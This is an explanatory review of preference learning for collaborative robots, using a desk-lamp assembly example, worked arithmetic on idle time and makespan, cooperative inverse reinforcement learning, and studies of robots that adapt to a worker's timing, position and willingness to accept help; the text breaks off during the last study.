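# Preference learning for robots that share work with people

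## What does it mean for a robot to account for a person's preferences?

Preference learning means estimating what a person prefers from their choices, corrections, words or behaviour. Roboticists want it mainly for human-robot collaboration, in which a person and a robot both act on a shared task and what each one does affects the other's progress. They might assemble a gearbox, carry a sofa, or search a building while the person gives directions from another room. People differ in the order in which they like to take the steps, in what they would rather leave to the robot, and in how fast and how close to them they are happy for it to move. Researchers often argue that a robot must represent these differences somehow if the pair is to work efficiently. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as a preference and what counts as efficient, and researchers use both words loosely.

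Robots that share work with people are still a small part of robotics. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. These figures include robots that nobody works near. *Collaborative robots shipments will more than double by 2030*, from the market-research firm Interact Analysis, estimates that nearly 58,000 collaborative robots, which are arms designed to run next to people, were shipped in 2025, up 14.5% from the year before. If the two counts are comparable, which is not certain, collaborative robots made up a little under a tenth of the new robots. Some of these may also work alone, for example loading a machine.

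### One job, in words and in symbols

A worker at a bench assembles a desk lamp from four parts: a base, a switch, a socket and a shade. The base has to go first and the shade last, but the switch and the socket can go on in either order. A robot arm beside the bench fetches the parts from a shelf, one at a time, and sets them down within her reach.

A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next: which parts are on the lamp, which lie on the bench, where the arm is, and what the worker is doing. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state; the arm can fetch the switch, fetch the socket, or wait. A *policy* is a rule for which action an agent takes in each situation. "Fetch the parts in the order of the parts list" and "fetch whatever the worker will need next" are both policies. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the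 job, from empty bench to finished lamp. A *reward function* gives each action or trajectory a number, and the robot's planning software searches for a policy that makes the total as large as possible.

*Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks* (Hayes and Marge, 2020) uses notation that is close to standard. The transition model δ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a trajectory is τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of picking a in s. The reward for a single step is r(s, a), and the reward for a whole run, R(τ), is the sum of its step rewards. Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. In a shared task the worker also acts, so the next state depends on both the robot's action a_R and the worker's action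 a_H. The transition model becomes δ(s′ | s, a_R, a_H), and the robot controls only a_R.

Some made-up numbers show how a preference can enter. Suppose the reward for a run of the lamp job is

R(τ) = 100·g(τ) − 0.1·T(τ) + w·m(τ)

where g is 1 if the run ends with a finished lamp and 0 if it does not, T is the time taken in seconds, and m is 1 if the switch goes on before the socket and 0 otherwise. The weight w belongs to the individual worker. Let both orders take 140 seconds. For a worker with w = 5, a switch-first run scores 91 and a socket-first run 86. For a colleague with w = −5 the scores are 81 and 86, so the same planner, with the same formula, now fetches the socket first. A worker with w = 0 does not mind. The formula also breaks down into single steps without trouble: since the state records which parts are on the lamp, the planner can award w at the moment the switch goes on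 with no socket in place.

The first term of the formula is the *task goal*, the condition under which the job counts as done, no matter who does it or how. The last term is a preference. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) treats reward functions as encoding both what the task is and how the robot should perform it, and adds that they are extremely hard to design by hand for complex tasks. In this formula, the goal and the preference are separate terms, so anyone can identify them. They may be harder to separate in a reward function that software has estimated from a person's behaviour.

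### Where the goal stops and the preference starts

In *Learning Human Preferences for Physical Human-Robot Cooperation*, a thesis about robots that carry bulky things with people, Van der Spaa (2024) criticizes the literature for using "intention" and "preference" interchangeably. In the thesis, an intention is what someone is trying to achieve, and a preference is how they like to do it. When two partners move a box, the intention is where the box should end up, and a preference might be to slide it until it has to go over something. When they restack a pile of boxes, the intention is the final stack, and the preferences concern the order of moves and the piles in between.

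She also concedes that the distinction between a preference and an intention depends on how much of the task is being described. A preference within a larger task can be the intention of a subtask. For example, "switch next" is a preference within the work on the whole lamp, but it is also the goal of the next half-minute. In the research, a robot that has "learned a person's preferences" may therefore have learned to predict the next step, which is useful to a fetching arm whether that step is called a preference or a goal.

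In the lamp case, a worker may have preferences about the order of steps (switch or socket first), the division of work (who holds the base while she screws the shade on), timing (some people like the next part waiting for them, while others hate a cluttered bench) and manner, such as the arm's speed, route and distance from her face. None of these changes what counts as a finished lamp. But sometimes a preference does affect the result. Hayes and Marge describe a robot that a user sends to survey the inside of a building and return pictures. One user wants a single picture from the spot that shows most of the room, so they can decide quickly. Another wants several pictures from different angles before deciding. The robot completes the survey either way, but the pictures differ. So it is best to treat a preference as a person's ranking of ways to reach the task goal, or of outcomes. This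 leaves open what properties such a ranking must have.

People's preferences may vary more on some things than on others. In a driving study, Bıyık found that users' preferences varied widely on keeping to the centre of the lane and on distance from the road's edge, but were very similar on speed and avoiding collisions. Driving is a poor stand-in for work at a bench, because a driver's wish for a quick journey differs from a worker's comfort with a robot arm sweeping past her shoulder. But if preferences at a bench followed a similar pattern, one setting would serve everybody on the things people agree on, and only how the robot does the work would need to be fitted to each person.

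### Ability, habit and speed

Suppose the worker always fits the switch first. The recorded trajectories would look the same under several explanations. She may prefer this order. She may have trained on an older lamp that allowed no other order, and never have thought about it since. She may have a stiff shoulder that makes the socket awkward until the switch is in. Or the robot arm may always have brought the switch first, which left her little choice.

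The symbols help keep the explanations apart. Ability and working speed belong to the transition model δ, which determines what happens, and how soon, when she tries something. Preference belongs to the reward function R. Habit belongs to her policy π, which describes what she actually does, and a habitual policy may not score highest under her own R. How the arm should help depends on the explanation. If the switch comes first out of habit, she might welcome the suggestion of a better order. If she prefers it first, she will probably find the suggestion a nuisance. If her shoulder is the reason, the arm should hold the socket for her. The word "speed" is especially confusing because it can refer to how fast a person can work, which is an ability, or how fast she wants the arm to move, which is a preference.

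Van der Spaa first built a planner for a person and a two-armed robot who rotate a large box together. It predicted the person's posture and the load on their hands, and chose a sequence of steps that limited physical strain. In a small user study, the plans considerably reduced the time people spent in postures of high ergonomic risk. She also found evidence in the tests that an ergonomic model cannot explain many people's preferences. She writes that people do not necessarily prefer what is healthy for them, that they dislike being forced into large changes, and that habits can be strong. In the rest of the thesis, she instead estimated preferences from people's behaviour. In the carrying task, she corrected for the robot's own influence on that behaviour.

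### What counts as efficient

Suppose the arm needs 30 seconds to fetch each part and the worker needs 20 to fit it. The base reaches her at 30 seconds and the shade at 120, so she finishes at 140. The *makespan*, the time from the start of a job to the end of its last step, is therefore 140 seconds. Her *idle time*, the time she spends waiting for the arm, is 30 seconds at the start and 10 before each of the other three parts, for a total of 60. The arm stands still for the last 20 seconds, and both are busy for the remaining 60.

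If a quicker colleague, who fits a part in 10 seconds, works at the bench instead, the makespan falls to 130 seconds, but her idle time rises to 90 seconds, more than two thirds of the job. An experimenter who reported only idle time would rank this team as worse, even though it finishes the lamp sooner.

Some researchers also use idle time, along with the overlap between the partners' actions, to measure *fluency*, which is how well those actions fit together. Others use a questionnaire, so the fluency results in two papers can be measurements of different things.

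Task time alone doesn't capture the full burden on the person. One can also count *interventions*, the times she has to stop and correct the robot. Hayes and Marge planned to measure total time and the number of verbal corrections and clarifications, and to ask about satisfaction in a separate survey. Their paper describes work in progress and has no results, so it doesn't test their hypothesis that adapted navigation makes the interaction more efficient. Another measure is *effort*. Fant-Male and Pieters (2025), in *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives*, describe methods that divide up the work by weighing total completion time (makespan) against the worker's energy expenditure and mental workload. Researchers commonly measure workload with a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX, though some track heart-rate variability during the job instead.

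Perceived efficiency is different from measured efficiency. In a polishing task that Fant-Male and Pieters cite, women perceived a performance benefit from a high level of automation and men did not. An employer or a designer may care about satisfaction for its own sake, but a report that the work felt faster doesn't show that it was faster unless someone also timed it. In their review, Fant-Male and Pieters sort the measures now in use into business (cycle rate, completion time, cost), human (stress, fatigue, acceptance) and technical (error rate, latency) measures. They ask for studies to cover all three kinds because results are currently hard to compare.

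### What robots adapt to in practice

The review, which covers manufacturing, is also a good guide to which parts of a robot's behaviour researchers have adapted to individuals. Fant-Male and Pieters searched in January 2025 for work published since 2018, read 200 papers in full and kept 80. They excluded low-level control, such as collision avoidance and adjusting where the robot hands over an object, so their count omits some of the work on how robots move.

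In a large proportion of the 80 works, the robot adapts to the worker's performance, such as their speed, experience or fatigue. Another main area is the worker's preferences, often for the order of steps, the interface or the means of communication. The examples below come from works the reviewers chose as representative.

| What the robot or system changes | What it responds to | How |
|---|---|---|
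| Order of steps | The person's preferred order | Learns the order and rearranges its own actions to fit |
| Division of work | Energy expenditure and makespan | Reassigns steps between person and robot during the job |
| Timing | The worker's proficiency | Adjusts the robot's timing to help balance the assembly line |
| Motion | The person's preference, to promote trust | Alters speed, separation and proximity |
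| Information shown | A user profile | Customises displays on a tablet, a watch or augmented-reality glasses |

Only some of this research accounts for preferences. Several works in the review plan rest or shifts from a worker's age, body weight and gender. Such a schedule is personal, but it can be made without considering what the worker wants. Fant-Male and Pieters worry that when a system dictates what someone is capable of, that person has little room to work by their own sense of how they are doing. Workers seem to want a say. In studies that the review cites, they preferred having input on who does what to leaving it to a foreman or an automated system, and they tended to give physical steps to the robot and keep the cognitive ones.

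### With and without learning

A robot can suit a person without learning anything. The designer can choose a default speed and route that most people find acceptable. The worker then has nothing to adjust, but how well this works depends on how much people agree. The designer can also provide settings and let the worker choose, though people seem to differ in whether they want to do this. In one study cited in the review, users could adjust a robot arm's speed, its distance from them and how close it came to their heads. Those with experience of such robots were happy to tune the values by hand, while novices preferred the system to pick them.

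Alternatively, the robot can estimate a model of the person's preferences from feedback. The person may say which of two trajectories they like better, or correct the robot physically. In one of van der Spaa's studies, a robot arm carried an object around an obstacle, and users took hold of the arm to show it a better way. From a few such corrections, the software estimated preferences about path and speed that it could apply between new start and end points. The robot can also adapt during the work. In her carrying task, it began with a standard policy and an initial guess at the person's preferences, and revised the guess after every joint attempt, so one robot can combine a default with a learned model.

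Each of these approaches has drawbacks. A default fits badly for anyone unlike the average, and a menu takes attention and covers only what the designer foresaw. A learned model needs data that a busy person has to supply, and it can be wrong. Adapting during the work makes the arm less predictable, which Fant-Male and Pieters warn may reduce trust, and also safety if errors occur. The lamp has only one free choice of order, so a toggle on the bench would be enough. A product with ten parts that can go on in any order has 3,628,800 possible sequences, too many to list in a menu, so estimating what the worker wants begins to look reasonable despite the drawbacks.

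## Why would ignoring a person's preferences slow the work down?

A robot that works out what a person wants can save time only if a wrong guess loses time. For example, a person may be able to fit two parts, A and B, in either order but want to fit A first. The robot takes 10 seconds to fetch each part, and the person takes 20 seconds to fit it.

| The robot first brings | What the person does | Fits A | Fits B | Job ends at |
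|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fits A, then B | 10–30 s | 30–50 s | 50 s |
| B | Leaves B on the bench and waits for A | 20–40 s | 40–60 s | 60 s |
| B | Has the robot take B back (10 s) before it fetches A | 30–50 s | 50–70 s | 70 s |
| B | Accepts B and fits it first | 30–50 s | 10–30 s | 50 s |

Bringing B first adds 10 seconds, 20 seconds or nothing, depending on how she reacts. Ignoring a preference therefore slows the work only when the person acts on that preference. Someone who goes along with a sequence they dislike may think less of the robot, but the job takes no longer.

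Waiting adds 10 seconds because the partners no longer work at the same time. If the robot brings A first, it fetches B while she fits A, but if it brings B first, it has finished both trips before she starts. With two parts, the delay is always the fetching time or the fitting time, whichever is shorter.

Mistakes later in a job can cause less delay. Suppose there is a third part, C, which she wants to fit last, and the robot brings A, then C, then B. B arrives at 30 seconds, just as she finishes A, and the job ends at 70 seconds, the same as with the right order. The mistake causes no delay because this robot fetches parts faster than she fits them. The arm in the lamp example is slower than she is, taking 30 seconds to fetch a part that she fits in 20. If it brings the socket before the switch and she insists on fitting the switch first, she finishes the lamp at 150 seconds instead of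 140.

### Where the time goes

Ignoring a person's preferences can slow the work down when the robot brings a part other than the one they want next, because they then have to wait for the right one. Waiting already slows shared work, even when preferences aren't the cause. In *Benchmarking human-robot collaborative assembly tasks* (2024), fifteen participants took longer to assemble a product with a robot than by hand, partly because they often had to wait for it to finish an operation. They could also pick up nearby parts faster than the robot could, and it had to move slowly to line up screws. In *Bilevel Optimization for Just-in-Time Robotic Kitting and Delivery* (2022), choosing which batch of parts to bring next shortened both idle time and total time in most scenarios with supply delays.

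Doing something and then undoing it usually takes a robot longer than waiting. The person may also have to undo her own corrections. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), some people who corrected a robot arm by pushing it accidentally taught it the wrong thing and had to push it back. But a correction can save work if the robot applies it widely. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other surplus blocks.

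The partners may also get in each other's way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a test with 25 people in Overcooked, a cooking game in which players have to agree on a strategy to avoid bumping into each other. Average scores ranged from 2.08 to 3.68 depending on which software agent they played with, compared with 3.25 for an expert human partner. The players need a convention, such as who passes on which side, and it works if both keep to it, even if neither likes it. Giving way can also reduce efficiency. In a shared-workspace study, *Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams* (2020), when goals conflicted often, people preferred a robot that sometimes took actions to support them, but that robot was less efficient than one that only worked on the task.

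A robot that behaves unexpectedly may also take up a person's attention, because they have to keep checking what it will do next. The closest evidence comes from a study of a robot that asks questions. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 participants walked to a workstation while remembering ten words. A robot sometimes asked where they were going so that it could bring the right pen. People recalled about 75% of the words whether or not the robot asked, but they rated it as less helpful when it did. The memory task may have been too hard to reveal a difference, as the researchers acknowledge. Answering a question also differs from trying to predict a robot, so this is weak evidence either way.

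Finally, the person may stop using the robot. If she fetches parts as fast as it does, she can do the two-part job alone in 60 seconds. Working with a robot that brings the wrong part and has to take it back is then slower than working alone, and working with one that makes her wait is no faster. This arithmetic gives her a reason to leave the robot switched off, but it doesn't show that workers do so.

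### Is it worth asking?

Suppose that a share p of people want A first, and that anyone who gets the wrong part waits for the right one. A robot that knows only p should bring whatever the majority wants. Its average loss is then

10 · min(p, 1 − p) seconds per job.

If 70% of people want A first, a robot that ignores preferences loses an average of 3 seconds per job. The robot could ask instead. In the pen-fetching study, a question and its answer took about 5 seconds. If the preference is stable, the robot needs to ask only once, so asking avoids a loss of 3 seconds after one job and 6 after two, which is more than the question took. If 95% of people want A first, the average loss is half a second per job, and it takes ten jobs to make up the time spent asking.

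This calculation favors asking, because it assumes that everybody waits for the right part. If half the people who get the wrong part simply fit it, the average loss at p = 0.7 drops to 1.5 seconds, and asking doesn't save time overall until the fourth job. The calculation also assumes that the robot never learns from what it sees. If a robot brings A and the person leaves it lying there until B arrives, the robot knows what to bring next time. It loses 3 seconds on average in the first job and nothing afterwards, which is better than spending 5 seconds on a question. People who accept the wrong part reveal nothing, but they don't delay the work either. Asking does better when mistakes waste more time. If people send the wrong part back, the average loss is 6 seconds, and asking saves time on the first job.

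Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, worked out that a robot's question can help only if the person's actions so far fit more than one goal and the robot has reason to act differently for each. In their example on a grid, up to five steps can pass before the person's route reveals the goal. If the robot's own routes diverge at step 4, a question may be worthwhile at steps 4 and 5. If they diverge only at step 7, the robot can watch instead, because it will know the goal before it has to choose. Since the five-step worst case may be rare, they then replaced it with the expected number of steps until the person takes an action that fits only one goal.

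*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a simpler rule. The robot measures its uncertainty about the goal as the entropy H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), and asks when H exceeds an interruption penalty multiplied by the logarithm of the number of plausible goals. The penalty is high just after a question and then declines. With two plausible goals, one of which has probability 0.7, H is 0.61 and log 2 is 0.69, so the robot asks once the penalty falls below 0.88. But the rule ignores how much time a wrong guess would lose, so the robot may ask even when the answer wouldn't change what it does.

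### The general argument

In a shared task, the value of a robot's action depends on what the person does next. She acts according to a policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), where θ stands for her preferences, which the robot can't see. The robot's *best response* to a given policy is the policy that earns the highest expected reward alongside it. If θ changes, her policy may change, and so may the robot's best response. A robot that doesn't know θ has to choose one policy for all the values it considers possible. On average, it can't do better than a robot that knows θ, and it will do worse if no single policy is best for all those values.

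Reasonable evidence suggests that a partner's policy affects how well a team performs. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), software agents that had trained with copies of themselves played Overcooked very well with those copies. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to work with that model. The pattern also appeared with real people, though less strongly. This doesn't show that preferences were responsible, because people's policies also differ through skill and habit. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) makes the link to preferences explicit by giving simulated partners hidden rewards on top of the task reward. One cook might gain 5 points for each onion picked up, while another loses 5. Both want to deliver the soup, but a robot should leave the onions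 to the first cook and fetch them for the second.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning means estimating a reward function from someone's behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal or close to it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into a game for two players, a human H and a robot R. They define it as

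M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

The states S, the transition model T and the discount factor γ are as before, and A^H and A^R are the players' possible actions. Θ is the set of possible preferences, and P₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ. At each step, both see the state, choose an action, see what the other did and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). In the two-part job, θ is "A first" or "B first", "A first" has probability p under P₀, and the reward falls with every second.

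Because the reward is shared, the robot has a reason to find out θ without anyone adding learning as a separate aim. The robot also doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that has observed someone's desire for coffee should help her get coffee, not want it for itself.

In this game, the person also has a reason to teach, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats her as if she were working alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ.

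Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each item, she earns 1.00 on her turn, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each remains the better choice down to θ = 41/92, or about 0.45, where the two totals, 92 staples and 51 of each item, are worth the same to her. So a robot that assumes people always do what is best for them at the moment will misread someone who is trying to be helpful.

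The robot's actions also affect what it can learn. If it brings part A and the person fits it, she may have wanted A or just accepted it. If it brings part B and she waits, her preference is obvious, but the robot has lost 10 seconds. A robot can sometimes learn the person's preference without the delay. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooking robot that favours actions useful for many dishes. If the dish could be a salad or a stew, the robot gathers the ingredients they share and leaves the person to put the kale in the bowl or the pan. Its planner scores each possible sequence of actions on how many goals it would serve and how much the person's next move would reveal. The researchers report that the robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives they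 tested. The method assumes that the robot has a list of the possible goals and that the person doesn't change her mind halfway.

Finding the best pair of policies is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state. They also proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. A belief about the person's preferences is therefore enough for optimal behaviour, but an efficient robot doesn't always need one, because the best action may be the same for every θ.

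The reduction also assumes that one planner can set both policies, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". In practice the robot needs a model of how people behave. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation exponentially and drops the requirement that the human be rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) reports that exact solutions are still intractable in general, and identifies a class of games in which a single step settles the robot's uncertainty.

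The Minecraft assistant is an approximate solution on a much larger scale, with more than 10^400 possible goals where earlier work had fewer than 20. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant as a best response to a model of human players, which they based partly on recordings of five people. With one standard learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because it lost a point for each wrong block and placed mostly wrong blocks when it didn't know the goal. A robot that is unsure what people want may lose time in the same way, by not helping. The final assistant learned to predict the goal and the player's moves separately from choosing its own moves. Real players then needed fewer building actions than they did alone, which saved them effort but may or may not have saved time.

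### When the unknown is attitude to risk

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning compares policies by their average reward, but some people would accept a worse average to avoid a bad surprise. *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017) extends the method to cover this preference. In the paper's example, a passenger in a self-driving taxi could take a route with an expected cost of 30 and a variance of 400, or one with an expected cost of 35 and a variance of 100. She wants to minimize the expected cost plus θ times the variance. With θ = 0.01, the first route scores 34 and the second 36, so she prefers the first. With θ = 0.05, the scores are 50 and 40, so she prefers the second.

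The taxi isn't given θ. If it assigns the two values equal probability, it uses their average, 0.03, and takes the steadier route unless the passenger overrides it. She can do so at any point, but each override carries a penalty. She has no reason to override before the routes split, since both types of passenger want to go the same way until then. A single override at the split reveals which type she is, so she doesn't need to intervene again.

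The machine can also be risk-neutral, aiming to serve the average passenger, or risk-averse, aiming to avoid serving an unusual one very badly. If both the person and the machine are risk-neutral, the model becomes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Capponi and colleagues compared strategies numerically, without human participants. The strategy that let the person override the machine always came closest to the result achieved when θ is known from the start, and the strategy that ignored risk did worst.

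At a bench, the equivalent might be a quick way of fetching that sometimes drops a part and a slower way that never does. But learning a person's preferences doesn't always make the work more efficient. In the taxi example, the taxi serves the cautious passenger better by learning θ, even though her preferred route has an average cost of 35 instead of 30. In both games, the machine maximizes whatever the person values, which makes the work faster only to the extent that she values speed.

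### When the argument fails

The argument applies only when the partners' work is connected. If the person takes parts from her own shelf while the robot packs boxes at the other end of the bench, the robot's best policy doesn't depend on the order she prefers. Many jobs include some work that is independent in this way. In Minecraft, the assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but it needs specific information to add the final decorations.

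The argument also fails if people have no preference or don't act on the one they have. In the two-part job, both kinds of people finish in 50 seconds whichever part comes first.

People can also adapt to the robot. If it always brings B first, the worker may soon lay out her tools for B and lose no time. When people adapt like this, a predictable robot may be better than one that keeps adjusting, because two partners who adapt at once can each switch to the other's old plan. A robot can also tell people what to do. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a person and a robot turned a table together. Every participant who received spoken commands switched to the robot's strategy, although several people in pilot studies had wanted to impose their own.

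Learning a person's preferences can take more time than it saves. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives a stopping rule in which the robot subtracts a penalty for asking each possible question from the information it expects to gain, and stops asking when the result is negative for every question. Learning is hardest to justify when a person does a job only once or has preferences that change from day to day. If 95% of people want A first and the worker will leave after one job, a question that takes 5 seconds saves only half a second on average, so the robot should just bring A.

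## Do teams work faster when the robot adapts to the person?

A direct test of whether learning preferences speeds up the work would time the same job with two robots that differ only in whether they know what the person wants. Several experiments come close to this, but in most of them the robot adapts to something other than a preference, such as how quickly a person works or where they put their hands. Several also measure a score or a cost instead of time.

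In the lamp job, an arm that learns how long the worker takes to fit a switch can bring the next part at the right moment, so she may finish sooner. But her speed is part of the transition model δ, not her reward function R, so the arm hasn't learned a preference. An experiment supports preference learning only if the robot couldn't have achieved the same gain by learning the worker's speed, position or habits.

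### Adapting to speed and position

When a job repeats, a robot can use what it observed in one run to plan the next. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) describes a system, RAPIDDS, that does this. After each run, or cycle, RAPIDDS updates one model of how long the person takes on each step and another of where they move during it.

The timing model uses a normal distribution for the duration of each step. If the mean for brushing starts at 30 seconds and the person keeps taking 20, the mean moves towards 20. The planner estimates the makespan (total completion time) of a possible schedule by drawing durations from these distributions many times and averaging the resulting makespans.

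The position model gives every point in the workspace a penalty of e^(−βd), where d is the distance from that point to the nearest point on the person's path. The penalty is 1 on the path and falls towards 0 further away. With β at 5 per metre, for instance, it is 0.61 at 10 centimetres and 0.08 at half a metre. The penalty for a robot motion is the highest penalty of any point it passes through. For a new person, the robot starts with the average penalty over people it has seen before, then adjusts it towards this person's behaviour.

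The planner looks for the schedule with the lowest value of

z = z_t + γ·z_s + λ·z_d

where z_t is the makespan, z_s is the total position cost of the robot's steps, and z_d is a penalty for always giving the same steps to the same partner. The penalty makes the robot try different divisions of work in early cycles, so that it can see how the person does each step. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best schedules so far and keeps the improvements, decides who does what and in which order. It can also tell the robot to wait. A diffusion model, which generates motions from random noise, supplies the robot's movements, and the planner steers it towards ones that are quick and keep clear of the person.

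Cuellar and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm with a painting job. The person opens a vice and secures a workpiece in it while the robot moves paint from a left tray and a right tray into a bowl in the middle. At the end, either of them brushes the paint on. If the person secures the workpiece with their left hand, a robot reaching for the left tray gets in the way. But the robot has to choose which tray to start with before it can see which hand the person uses.

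A made-up example shows how knowing which hand a person uses can change the robot's choice. Suppose that reaching straight for the left tray while the person secures the piece takes 20 seconds, with a penalty of 0.8 if they use the left hand and 0.1 if they use the right. A detour takes 26 seconds, with a penalty of 0.2 either way. The robot chooses the action with the lower score, which is the time plus γ times the expected penalty. If half of earlier people used each hand, the expected penalty for the straight reach is 0.45. With γ = 12, the straight reach scores 25.4 and the detour 28.4, so the robot reaches straight across. Once it knows that this person uses the left hand, the straight reach scores 29.6, so it takes the detour. With γ = 25, the detour is already slightly better before the robot knows which hand the person uses, at 31 against 31.25.

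The arm behaved much like this in the demonstration. The table shows what the arm did with someone who used their left hand, when it could visit the trays in either order.

| Weight on distance (γ) | Before it has learned the hand | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Picks an order at random and may get in the way | Visits the left tray early, while the person is still opening the vice |
| 25 | Makes slower, wider movements while the person secures the piece | Visits the left tray early and moves efficiently |
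| 85 | Stands still while the person secures the piece | Visits the left tray early and doesn't need to stand still |

At the two higher weights, learning the hand saves time because, without that knowledge, a cautious robot has to move slowly or stop. At the lowest weight, learning the hand mainly keeps the arm out of the person's way. When the job required the right tray first, learning the hand made the robot slower, because the robot could no longer change the order and had to take a detour.

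Cuellar and colleagues then tested the system on 32 people aged 18 to 35, with a median age of 22. They trained half of the participants to secure the piece with the right hand and the rest with the left, and half to brush quickly and the rest slowly. Each person practiced until they worked consistently, which usually took five to eight rounds. Everyone then did seven rounds with each of four systems, in varying orders. One adapted to both timing and position, one only to timing, one only to position, and one to neither.

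The researchers compared the first round with the average of the last three. Adapting to timing significantly reduced the temporal cost (p < .005), and adapting to position did the same for the position cost (p < .001). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if adaptation had no effect. The temporal cost in the planner's formula is the makespan, the total time to finish the job, so this is decent evidence that a robot can shorten a job by learning how fast its partner works. Much of the saving probably came from brushing, the only step either partner could do, because the robot could take it over from slow brushers and leave it to fast ones.

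It is harder to say how much time the teams saved. Cuellar and colleagues report changes in cost, not completion times, and a small saving can have a small p-value if it is consistent. Comparing the first round with the last three also leaves out any time the team lost while the robot was still learning. That loss might matter over seven cycles, though it would hardly matter over thousands of cycles on an assembly line.

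In the survey, people ranked systems that adapted to position above those that didn't (p < .005). They also agreed more that the team worked fluently and that the robot improved with these systems, and less that the robot got in their way. Cuellar and colleagues report no similar advantage for adapting to timing, which was the adaptation that shortened the job, so the survey doesn't show that people noticed or valued it.

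A simulated fetching game suggests that a robot doesn't always need to model both position and timing. The four kinds of partner were either fast or slow and took either a middle or an outside route. Over 16 cycles, the full system found better plans than the position-only version for three of the four, and better plans than the timing-only version for two. In the other comparisons, it did about as well.

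Cuellar and colleagues call the choice of hand a preference, but participants used the hand the experimenters assigned. Assigning the behaviour was a sensible way to balance the groups, and it let the researchers know what the robot should learn. But someone following instructions may not mind which hand they use or how fast they brush. The robot could still plan around people because it only needed to learn what they did.

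The formula's weight γ can express a preference, because it sets how much extra time the robot should take to keep its arm further away, and people plausibly disagree about that. Cuellar and colleagues noticed that some participants seemed more comfortable than others with the robot close by. Their system doesn't learn γ from the person, but they suggest adapting it in future work. A robot that did so would be learning a preference, though the job might take longer with a nervous partner.

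### Adapting to whether people accept help

Some robots give advice or take over, and people differ in how readily they go along with that. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, studied this in a computer game. A person steers a robot across a frozen lake, laid out as an 8-by-8 grid, and has to avoid holes and slippery squares. The person can identify slippery squares with 90% accuracy in clear areas but only 40% in fog. The robot's accuracy is 75% everywhere, so it is better than the person only in fog.

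Each round starts with a score of 80. The team loses 1 point for each step, 10 for each fall and 2 for each use of a special sensor, and gains 30 for reaching the goal. A team that reaches the goal in 20 steps with one fall and two uses of the sensor scores 76. Time doesn't affect the score, so a player who thinks for a minute before every move loses no points.

In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people and analysed the results of 29. Each played two rounds with each of five robots. One robot never intervened. The other four used the same rule for when to step in. Two of them blocked the person's move, and two took control by replacing it with their own. One robot in each pair explained why. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, and explanations didn't significantly improve the score. However, the robot most people liked least was the one that took control without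 explaining. The favourite was the one that blocked the move and explained why.

People in this experiment had preferences about how the robot should behave, but following them wouldn't have produced the best score. However, Natarajan and colleagues calculate that their test of the scores had a statistical power of only 0.37, meaning that a study of the same size would detect such an effect about 37% of the time. They say more data are needed.

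The second experiment tested an adaptive robot, which estimates how likely the person is to comply and updates the estimate whenever they accept or oppose an intervention. In the simplest version, the robot starts by treating every probability of compliance as equally likely. After two acceptances and one refusal, it estimates the chance of compliance at (1 + 2) / (2 + 3), or 0.6. The robot then uses its estimate to predict the person's reactions in many simulated continuations of the game, and chooses whether to go along with the move, block it or take over.

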